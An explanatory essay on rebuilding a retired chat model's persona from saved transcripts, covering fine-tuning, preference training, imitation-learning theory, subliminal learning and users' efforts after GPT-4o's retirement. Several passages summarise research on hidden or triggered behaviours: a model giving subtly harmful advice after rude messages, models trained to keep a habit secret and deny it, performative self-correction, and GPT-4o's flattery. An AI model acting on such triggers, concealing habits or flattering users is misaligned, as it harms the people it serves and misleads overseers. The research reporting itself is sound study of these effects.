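Repeating the notes may slow the drift. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes an experiment with the fictional characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used in their study of fading personas. One version gave the model a persona at the start and kept the full dialogue in its context, while another regularly updated memory notes. The updated notes improved every measure of the persona over 100 turns, especially style and the character's knowledge. In a second test, based on the party game Werewolf, the notes reduced personality drift for three of four models. GPT-4o-mini's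 drift fell from 0.036 to 0.008, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 0.013 to 0.015.

Condensing a conversation doesn't seem to have the same effect. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long programming sessions and found drift mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Summarising the session to free space neither reliably reset the drift nor made it worse. Adding a reminder of the assistant's persona brought back more of its usual tone in every model. Together with Kang and colleagues' failed instruction, this suggests that reminders can restore a model's tone more easily than they can change its decisions.

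## Training a new model on the old transcripts

Transcripts and notes affect a new model only while they are in its context. Fine-tuning on the log changes the model's weights, so the effect remains after the text is removed. The length of the log also matters less, because training processes it in pieces. But fine-tuning requires an open-weight model or a closed one whose maker sells fine-tuning.

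### How fine-tuning on a log works

Software first turns the log into pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is one of the old model's replies and xᵢ is the conversation leading up to it. If half of the 30 messages Ines and her model exchanged each day were the model's replies, her year of logs provides about 5,500 pairs.

Training then adjusts the recipient's weights, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

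loss(θ) = −[log p_θ(y₁ | x₁) + log p_θ(y₂ | x₂) + … + log p_θ(yₙ | xₙ)].

The loss is small when the new model gives the old replies a high probability. Each reply's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If the new model gives "Sleep" a probability of 2% at the point where the old model wrote it, that token adds 3.9 to the loss (−ln 0.02). At 50%, it would add 0.7. The software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next batch of prompt-reply pairs. One pass through the whole log is called an epoch, and trainers often run several.

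Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning on replies as the dominant method when outsiders have only the teacher's text. This method computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens, because otherwise the student would also learn to write like Ines, the user.

The training loss measures how well a new model fits the saved log, so two models can reach the same loss and still behave differently in situations the log doesn't cover.

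Many trainers leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them, a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write it as

W = W₀ + (α / r) B A.

W₀ is a block of original weights, B and A are two much thinner blocks, and α controls the size of the change. The rank, r, determines how thin B and A are. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers, but at rank 8 the trainer adjusts only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Adjusting fewer numbers greatly reduces the computing resources needed for training and also affects which traits pass to the student.

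### Preferring the logged reply to the recipient's own

Suppose the recipient keeps opening with a paragraph of sympathy. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the old model's dry opening more likely, but never shows the recipient its own reply as something to avoid. Preference training does. It uses a logged reply, y⁺, and a reply that the recipient wrote to the same message, y⁻. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has this loss for each pair:

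−log σ( β [ log (p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] ).

Here p_ref is a frozen copy of the recipient from before training, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a constant, often 0.1. At the start both ratios equal 1, so the loss is about 0.69. If the logged reply becomes ten times as likely as before and the recipient's own reply a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49 with β = 0.1.

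*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) describes SPIN, a method that needs only the logged pairs. The new model generates its own replies, is trained to favour the logged ones, and then generates new replies for the next round. The original paper, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), lists as a limitation that the fixed set of target replies limits the model's performance, but a reconstruction aims only to match those replies.

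*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) found that SPIN performed best after its third round and then declined. The paper's steadier variant, trained on 50,000 examples, did better on general benchmarks than ordinary fine-tuning on 200,000. Anyone using either method on a log would need to test the model on held-out conversations after every round.

Preference training also penalises harmless differences. If the log contains "Sleep on it" and the new model writes "Leave it until morning", training makes the second phrase less likely, although the old model might have used it the next day. These errors would tend to cancel out if the log had many replies to similar messages, but a personal log usually has only one reply to each.

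### What a retired model can no longer answer

The new model's own replies lead to situations that the log doesn't contain. Suppose it jokes about the hospital where a user's mother is a patient, and the user replies that the joke hurt. The old model never made that joke, so the log has no example of how it would have apologised. If the old model were still running, the trainer could send it the conversation and record its answer.

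DAgger, the algorithm Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), trains a learner on an expert's examples and then lets the learner act. The expert then gives the action it would take in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again with those answers added to the examples. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly distinguishes between giving feedback on a student language model's current replies and training it on a fixed set of the teacher's replies.

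A result by Ross and Bagnell shows how much a learner can lose without this help. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert would meet, and a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, T, because more steps give the model more chances to make a mistake and leave more later steps for each mistake to spoil. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, the bound allows an extra loss of 4, compared with 0.2 if mistakes didn't affect later steps.

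Ross and colleagues cite an example where each answer depends on the previous one, so an error makes every later answer wrong until another error reverses it. At a 1% error rate, their formula gives about 1.9 wrong answers in 20 steps and 29 in 100.

The result is a worst case, in which nothing brings the learner back after a mistake. Conversations can go better, because Ines writes half the messages and can correct the recipient or change the subject. But the hospital joke stays in the context, where it acts as an example for later replies.

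Later theory also weakens the result. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that with the log loss above, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. This requires the learner to use the same weights at every step and to be able, in principle, to reproduce the expert exactly. If the expert chooses at random, growth with the square of T can still be unavoidable unless it is possible to recover from mistakes.

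A chat model is the harder case because it samples its replies, and a new model with a different design may be unable to reproduce it exactly. However, in simplified text-generation experiments by Foster and colleagues, the length of the sequence made little difference to the imitator's performance.

Being able to query the old model wouldn't always help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, in the worst case, querying an expert brings no improvement over training on its examples. Losing the old model therefore does the most harm where it could have repaired a conversation after the new model made a mistake.

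Some newer methods replace part of the missing feedback. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes three that need only text. One uses written scores from the teacher, which a retired model cannot give. Another turns the teacher's replies into a marking scheme for each prompt. A third trains a discriminator, a program that tries to distinguish the teacher's replies from the student's, and rewards the student for replies that look like the teacher's. A trainer could build the marking schemes or the discriminator from a log and use them to score new replies to old messages, but any score for the hospital joke would be a guess based on other conversations.

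### What visible text can teach

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an early study of imitation, found that open models trained to imitate ChatGPT improved in style, persona and following instructions, but fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these shortfalls.

These findings are less discouraging for reconstruction, where persona is much of what people want. According to the study, a developer with an equally capable base model could easily mimic another model's persona and behaviour. The new model may also have broader knowledge than the retired one.

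Later distillation came closer to the teacher's overall quality. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) used a discriminator to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on text from GPT-5-Chat. The student's scores were comparable to its teacher's on one set of chat prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The earlier study's experience with crowd workers is a reason to be cautious about this result, and a quality score doesn't show whether two models would give Ines the same advice.

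Training can also copy the outward form of a disposition without the behaviour. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) describes an attempt to teach small models to check their work and admit uncertainty. Sadasivan trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 1,085 examples that a chain of other models had written. At first, its score on HumanEval, a coding test, appeared to double, but the test had been cutting off long answers, which hurt the original model more. With a higher length limit, the original scored 36.0% and the trained model 28.0%.

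The trained model learned phrases such as "let me reconsider", but after a user pointed out a mistake, it corrected its answer only 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% before training. Sadasivan calls this "self-correction theater".

A larger model, Gemma 4 E2B, showed a similar loss in French cooking. The share of required facts in its answers fell from 45.2% to 37.9%, although the training examples contained the correct information. Sadasivan explains that every example had the same warm opening and layout while the facts varied, so training reinforced the style most strongly. Ines's log also has one voice across hundreds of subjects. However, Sadasivan's largest model had the equivalent of only about 2.3 billion parameters, and bigger models may lose less.

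Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, had better results with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, such as one who uses gentle humour. They gave these statements to a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which answered prompts in character. The smaller model answered the same prompts without the statements, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer the larger model's replies. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and they trained it on those too.

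To test how robust the character was, Maiya and colleagues began a conversation with a reply from the untrained model, then prompted the trained model with "tell me more". A classifier judged whether the trained model's reply was in character. Its F1 scores for the three models ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 after DPO and from 0.86 to 0.95 after the full training. General abilities changed little for two benevolent characters and fell mainly for a deliberately malicious one.

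Training also made different models more alike. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits by how often each model chose to display them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after the models were trained on the same loving character. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, giving three models the same persona file did not make their compliance more similar.

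The improvement was mainly in manner, though. When a user asked where to buy steroids, every character refused, each in a different tone. The method also needs a description of the character and a model to act it out. Someone with only a log could write the description from it and use any logged replies as the preferred answers. A current model would have to write the remaining answers, and any mistake in the description would be trained into the new model.

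Visible examples, even rare ones, can also teach decisions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for help. In 100 of them, the helper began giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The trained assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of new conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

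The test conversations had several turns and covered new subjects, so the model had learned a conditional tendency from fewer than 2% of its examples. The same share of Ines's log would be about 92 replies. If the old model had stopped joking 92 times when she was upset, a recipient might learn when to stop as well as how to joke. But the stories were easier to learn from, because all 100 showed the same trigger and response.

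### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also acquire a trait from text that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with code and written reasoning.

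If old conversations contain such signals, training on them could restore some traits that no reader would find in the text. But the effect depends heavily on which model the student starts from. In Cloud and colleagues' work, the preference passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Let θ₀ be the starting weights that both models share, and suppose that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ_T. Let J be a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on any prompt then shift by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small training step to match those outputs, using squared error, its weights change by

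Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly towards the teacher if the trait affects the outputs at all, even when the outputs are only numbers. It cannot move in the opposite direction.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose that learning to love owls raises both weights by 0.1, and that the numbers the model writes depend on the first weight plus half the second, so they shift by 0.15. A student that learns to copy those numbers raises its first weight, and its second by half as much, so it also moves towards loving owls. In an unrelated model, the weights that affect the numbers may have nothing to do with owls.

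*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers only the first step near the shared starting weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also starts with a single step, then considers longer training.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs unrelated to any digit. They then trained a student network with the same starting weights, over many steps, to copy only those three outputs on images of random noise. The student identified real digits with 55% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing.

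On 78% of training steps, copying the extra outputs also pushed the student slightly towards recognising digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that push, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10%, although it copied the extra outputs just as well.

In large language models, Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect to a single steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Telling a teacher model to love cats changed it in roughly the same way as adding such a vector, and the student model learned a similar one. Different models represent the same idea in different ways, and vectors from OLMo made a Qwen model's number sequences harder to predict.

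The effect can also disappear within one model family. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that was told to love wolves. With LoRA at rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

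Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training (LoRA). Kitkana and Arora showed with a small network that LoRA isn't always necessary, but anyone trying to use subliminal learning with a language model would have reason to train with LoRA and keep the same system prompt afterwards.

### What passes when only the text survives

Most early experiments involved simple preferences. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested more complicated traits. The researchers taught a Qwen model an arbitrary function that turned four numbers into four others. The model then wrote 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary requests. The researchers removed anything related to the task from this output and trained a copy of the original model on the rest.

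The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that a model's predictions explain. The student reached 0.38, against 0.92 for the teacher. A simple linear formula fitted directly to the task's examples reached 0.27, so the student had learned some of the function's more complex structure.

The student model achieved this only because Dubiński and colleagues trained it on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. When they used only the teacher's output text, which is all a saved chat contains, R² was 0.00.

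Training on text alone was enough to improve a skill the student already partly had. Another teacher learned to count letters and then answered 11,000 unrelated requests. In the best version of the experiment, a student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while the teacher scored 95.2%. A student trained on the original model's answers did not improve.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen teacher's answers, which were unrelated to counting letters. Its letter-counting score was 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. The model could learn the task, reaching 80.9% when trained on direct examples.

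A conditional habit took far more text to transfer. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 number sequences did the same on 23.5% of such prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained other students on text alone, using 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. Neither kind of student answered in French without the trigger.

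*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) reports experiments on 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have a secret habit and deny it. One version became increasingly peppy as a conversation continued. Prasanna and colleagues trained the ordinary Llama model on this version's replies to single messages, which cannot show enthusiasm building over a conversation. When asked directly about hidden behaviour, the new model described the habit more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the version it was trained on.

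This shows that information about the habit passed to the student. It is weaker evidence that the student would become peppier in a long conversation, because the test counted confessions. The main experiments trained on the teachers' probabilities as well as their text, and training on text alone generally produced fewer confessions. In the text-only runs, removing every visible example of a habit made no significant difference.

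Averaged over all 14 habits, students confessed up to 65% of the time under the most direct prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same pretrained base but different later training, reached 63%. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different base, reached only 18%, but it is also much smaller, so the base may not explain the whole gap. A shared base isn't always necessary, since in another experiment in the same paper a simple liking for an animal passed from a Qwen model to Llama.

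### Who could recover more from the same log

These experiments suggest that a model's original developer could recover more from a set of logs than an outsider could. A developer that had lost an old chat model's weights but kept the base model could train that base on the logs, which might restore some tendencies that aren't visible in the text. An outsider training an unrelated model would mostly recover the visible ones. This would limit a commercial imitation of GPT-4o built on another company's model.

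Outsiders can sometimes train a model that shares the old one's starting weights. Prasanna and colleagues note that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 share starting weights and that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning between them. *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API. Users of a retired companion that ran on an open-weight base model could download that base if they could find out which one it was. A developer usually still has the old model's weights and could run them again.

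None of these experiments used one person's chat archive. The researchers chose the prompts, kept the teacher's instructions fixed and knew which model had written every reply. For the French-speaking habit, Dubiński and colleagues also discarded the half of the answers least characteristic of the teacher. Ines's log contains replies shaped by changing memories and product instructions, and some may come from other models. Training would treat all of them as the old model's behaviour.

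The amounts of data differ widely too.

| Experiment | Training data | Teacher's probabilities used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan, self-checking | 1,085 examples | No | Phrases copied, coding score fell |
| *Story Imprinting*, harmful advice | 6,000 stories, 100 showing the habit | No | 16% when triggered |
| Dubiński and colleagues, letter counting | 11,000 answers | No | Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% |
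| Maiya and colleagues, character | DPO pairs plus 12,000 transcripts | No | F1 of 0.86 to 0.95 in the follow-up test |
| Dubiński and colleagues, French habit | 90,000 number sequences | Yes | 23.5% when triggered |
| Dubiński and colleagues, French habit | 4.5 million number sequences | No | 17.0% when triggered, at best |

Ines has 5,500 replies, about as many as there were stories and half as many as there were letter-counting answers. That is probably enough to teach a voice and any decision that the old model made often. Teaching the French habit took over 800 times as many examples when only text was available, but those examples were number sequences, which are short and may carry less information than conversations.

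Training repeatedly on a small log is unlikely to make up for its size. Prasanna and colleagues compared one pass over 16,000 different examples with 16 passes over 1,000, keeping the total amount of training the same. The student's hidden preference for an animal reached 34% with the larger set and 2% with the smaller one, while its improvement in mathematics was about the same. They suggest that repetition leads a model to memorise particular wordings.

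A provider could pool millions of replies from many users, but these would not teach the tone the old model used with Ines.

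## The retirement of GPT-4o and the attempts to rebuild it

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, by Wu's count, and some people came to treat it as a friend or a writing partner. When OpenAI withdrew it, these users tried most of the methods described so far. They continued old chats on the new model, copied notes and memories into other products, and looked for ways to train a replacement. Because they had kept their transcripts, their attempts offer some evidence of how much of the model's behaviour could be restored from text alone. Most of that evidence is posts by users, few of whom tested anything systematically.

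### Two removals from ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Subscribers could then switch GPT-4o back on in their settings, but Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reports that free users could not.

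On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement and said it had brought the model back because some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as "creative ideation" and preferred its conversational style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026). It gave users 15 days' notice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier promised "plenty of notice", according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*. Later that year, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3.

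The API dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a newer edition of OpenAI's list.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it in ChatGPT; paying users get it back within days |
| 18 November 2025 | OpenAI tells developers that chatgpt-4o-latest will leave the API |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement from ChatGPT |
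| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | chatgpt-4o-latest leaves the API |
| 3 April 2026 | Access ends in custom GPTs on business and education plans |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for the May 2024 version in the API |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown date for the August and November 2024 versions in the API |

OpenAI said in its January announcement that nothing would change in the API "at this time". That was true of the dated GPT-4o versions from 2024, which developers could still use. But chatgpt-4o-latest, the text-only version that followed the one in ChatGPT, was already due to be removed four days after the retirement, and OpenAI had not produced the dated successor it had planned in March 2025. Fans considered the GPT-4o left in the API a poor substitute for the "latest" version, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion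 as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which summarises a report in Wired.

OpenAI supported its decision to retire GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company did not say which users it had counted. If it counted everyone, the figure includes free users, who had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August. If one user in twenty had the option, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. A daily figure also leaves out people who opened the model once or twice a week. GPT-4o's remaining users were a small minority in any case, but the 0.1% doesn't measure how many subscribers preferred it.

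### Old chats on a new model

If a user continued an old GPT-4o conversation after 13 February, GPT-5.2 wrote the next reply. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, also moved to a newer model. By the spring, OpenAI's help page listed GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 as the successors. Someone who kept one companion chat going could have had replies from three models within about two months.

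In Kang and colleagues' notation, OpenAI had changed M and left most of S in place. Ines's account would still have held the chats about her brother, her drafts and a year of dry advice. Real users' complaints fit that description, since many were about manner and judgement. One Reddit user quoted by Mint called GPT-5.2 "patronising" and complained that it "constantly tries deescalating everything". In August 2025, a user in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't* had described stories written with GPT-5 as "mechanical and detached". Another complained that GPT-5 lost track of a conversation after four paragraphs and changed a document against instructions, which are problems of competence more than character. These users don't always say whether they had continued an old chat or started a new one.

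Because GPT-4o returned in August 2025, a subscriber could talk to a companion on GPT-4o, then on GPT-5, then on GPT-4o again, all in the same chat. The February retirement does not allow this comparison, which psychologists call a reversal design. If a change appears when the experimenter alters one thing and disappears when the experimenter reverses it, the passage of time is unlikely to have caused the change. One user in the same thread did this with a companion chat that went back to January, and told others that their companions would return "just as they were before".

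The saved conversation was available under both models, so the difference this user noticed was not caused by a lost transcript. Apart from the user's own expectations, the likely causes are the weights and whatever OpenAI switched along with them, such as the system prompt. The user's report is not enough to tell these two apart. The user also knew which model was running and had just recovered something valuable, so they might have overlooked small differences. Even so, the report is the most direct evidence in the case that restoring the model achieved something that keeping the transcript had not.

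Models tend to imitate the text in their context, but how strongly they do so varies, and one of OpenAI's newer models barely did in Tian's experiments. This may explain why the old replies did not pull GPT-5 further towards GPT-4o's style, but nobody has published the same measurement for GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 continuing a GPT-4o chat.

OpenAI also tried to carry over GPT-4o's manner. It says feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. It cited these improvements as one reason for going ahead with the retirement. *ChatGPT users fear GPT-4o will soon be removed*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that GPT-4o's fans did not accept GPT-5.1 as the same thing.

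OpenAI had GPT-4o's weights and far more conversations than any user, so it probably had enough information to reproduce the model's behaviour. But it did not want an exact copy. Wu notes that the company had presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o partly because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". Users can make GPT-5.2's replies warmer, but there is no reason to expect that setting to restore dispositions that OpenAI had deliberately trained out. OpenAI did accept part of the complaint about tone, and promised in the retirement announcement to address "overly cautious or preachy responses".

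### Taking GPT-4o's character elsewhere

People who left ChatGPT had to bring their old conversations with them. Futurism's *As OpenAI Pulls Down the Controversial GPT-4o* reports that users in online forums exchanged tips on making Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, talk like GPT-4o.

Such a move starts with the ChatGPT export. The user picks out conversations from it and writes a persona document describing the character's name, habits of speech and history with the user. Both can then go into a Claude project or a similar feature that supplies the same instructions and files to each new chat. Choosing the excerpts is the hardest part. Affectionate exchanges are easy to find and show the new model how the old one sounded. Exchanges in which GPT-4o disagreed, refused or changed its tone are rarer but are better evidence of what it would do next.

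Until 13 February, a user could also have asked GPT-4o to write the persona document. That would have saved work, but Kang and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on a model's account of its own principles. It would have been more useful to send GPT-4o difficult messages several times each during the last two weeks and save the answers. The user could then have put some of the answers in the document as examples and used the rest to test the new model.

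ChatGPT's saved memories are easier to move than the conversations because they are short, but they are less useful for rebuilding GPT-4o's behaviour. They mostly record facts about the user, so a new model may receive details about a novel in progress or a sick parent without any examples of GPT-4o's replies.

In the OpenAI forum thread, one user followed another's advice to try Claude and was pleased to find it "just like 4o". The post doesn't mention importing any history, so the likeness may have come from Claude's ordinary manner. If so, a later success with a persona document would not show that the document had helped. The post also appears to describe only a first impression.

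Some users published what Futurism calls "training kits", which they claimed would let others "fine-tune" a model to match GPT-4o's personality. Such a kit could contain instructions to paste into a chat or example conversations for training, but only training would change the model's weights. Someone with a suitable computer could train an open-weight model on their own log and run it privately, so that no company could withdraw it. Because this model would be built on a different base model from GPT-4o, it would probably pick up mostly the traits visible in the text.

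GPT-4.1 was a more promising candidate, because it shares its starting weights with GPT-4o and OpenAI sold fine-tuning for it. But on 7 May 2026, 12 weeks after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped offering self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. In July it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027, but GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions shut down eight days later, so a companion rebuilt this way would have lasted less than a year.

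### Services that offered GPT-4o

The day after GPT-4o was first removed from ChatGPT, Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the model was still available through the API, so other companies' chat products could use it. Willison expected some users to look for GPT-4o outside ChatGPT. They might see a different product name and design while GPT-4o still wrote the replies.

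The best-known example is just4o.chat, which appeared around November 2025 and advertises itself to people who miss the model. Futurism describes a tutorial in which users import their memories from ChatGPT and can tick a box labelled "ChatGPT Clone". The service's terms refer to customers "choosing to use older GPT-4o checkpoints", which are saved versions of the model's weights. The most natural reading is that just4o.chat called dated versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, rather than an imitation as the word "Clone" suggests. It also offered models from other companies. The terms do not prove which model ran behind each menu option, and the service could have changed its models later.

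The table shows which model probably wrote the replies under each approach.

| Approach | Model writing the replies | What it received from the old chats |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing an old chat in ChatGPT | GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.3 Instant or GPT-5.4 | The conversation and ChatGPT's memories |
| Persona document and files | Claude, Grok or another model | Whatever the user copied |
| Training on a log | The model the user trained | The examples in the log |
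| just4o.chat with GPT-4o selected | Probably a dated version of GPT-4o | Imported memories |
| just4o.chat with another model selected | A model from OpenAI or another company | Imported memories |

This distinction matters when someone reports that just4o.chat brought a companion back. If GPT-4o was writing the replies, the user simply still had access to the model, and the success is little evidence of what memories can do for a different one. ChatGPT customers kept their conversations and the product but got new weights, while just4o.chat customers got weights close to the old ones, with only part of the old text and a different system prompt. Comparing the same user's experience in both places would have been informative and would have required only a few dozen saved messages.

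API access to GPT-4o is also ending. OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026. It had recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as the replacement, but shut that down too on 23 July. Services could use the dated versions of GPT-4o for longer, but the last two are due to stop on 14 January 2027. After that, a service would have to buy dedicated capacity from OpenAI, if the company agreed to sell it, or switch to another model.

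### What GPT-4o's defenders wrote

The largest study of these users is Wu's analysis of the Keep4o movement, which campaigned for the model on X. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o, excluding replies, reposts and quote posts. The posts were written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined each category of theme, reason and demand, and used GPT-4o mini to apply the definitions to the posts. The model rated 57,419 of them as clear enough to classify.

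About 40% of those posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories. The last column in the table below shows how well a human researcher agreed with the majority of five language models on a sample of 200 posts. It uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two coders agree on 90% of posts and would agree on 75% by chance, κ is (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.60.

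| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% | 0.62 |
| Interaction style and quality of replies | 30.6% | 0.58 |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% | 0.59 |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% | 0.80 |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% | 0.73 |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% | 0.52 |

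The least common of these six reasons includes shared history, the part of a relationship that a transcript preserves best. Posts about GPT-4o's style were nearly three times as common, which fits the idea that people mainly missed how the model replied. But users still had their old chats, so they had less reason to complain about losing them. The category also had the lowest agreement between the human and the models, so its exact share is uncertain.

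Only 2.3% of the classified posts were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service or using the API. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% asked for continued access, and 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or independent use, for example through a release of the weights. Wu's data therefore describe why people rejected the replacement, but contain little about whether anyone rebuilt GPT-4o successfully.

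The main limitation, which Wu lists, is that people who post under #keep4o cannot represent all GPT-4o users, because the hashtag selects those who wanted the model back. Someone who moved to Claude and was satisfied had little reason to keep posting under it, and migration tips may have appeared mostly in the replies that the study left out. The percentages also describe posts rather than accounts. Only 6,270 accounts posted, about ten times each on average, so prolific campaigners could have a large influence on the results. The checks on the coding are preliminary, and Wu has reported them for the reasons but not yet for the themes and demands.

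Companionship was only one reason people wanted GPT-4o back, according to a smaller study by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University. Lai examined nearly 1,500 posts from the week of the first removal. Just over a third described GPT-4o as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion, The Hans India reports. A writer who wants help with plots and a person who has lost a confidant may both ask for GPT-4o, but they would judge a replacement by different standards.

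### Other explanations for what users noticed

By late September 2025, months before GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI's safety router was already diverting some emotional messages to other models, so users who wrote mainly about personal troubles could have lost part of the old experience by then. About 21% of the Keep4o posts that made a demand objected to routing, safety mechanisms or similar changes to the model's behaviour. Someone comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-4o might be remembering GPT-4o as it was in early 2025, GPT-4o with routing in late 2025, or a mixture of the two.

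A model with a stricter policy can also look like a failed reconstruction. OpenAI faced nearly a dozen lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's flattery drew people into delusions or suicidal crises. Techzine describes the model answering ordinary messages with phrases such as "absolutely brilliant", and Altman said that some users had told him nobody had ever supported them before. If they valued that support, a new model trained to flatter less would disappoint them even if it knew their history well. An accurate reconstruction would have to bring back the flattery and its risks. The terms of just4o.chat list "psychological manipulation" and "dependency formation" among the risks of using the older versions.

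Expectations could also have affected the reports. Users knew when the model had changed, and many already distrusted the company. In the first post in the forum thread, a user claims that OpenAI had assured them in June 2025 that GPT-4o would stay available alongside GPT-5. A person who feels deceived may notice more faults in the replacement. The most common theme Wu found, in 15% of the classified posts, was how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust it.

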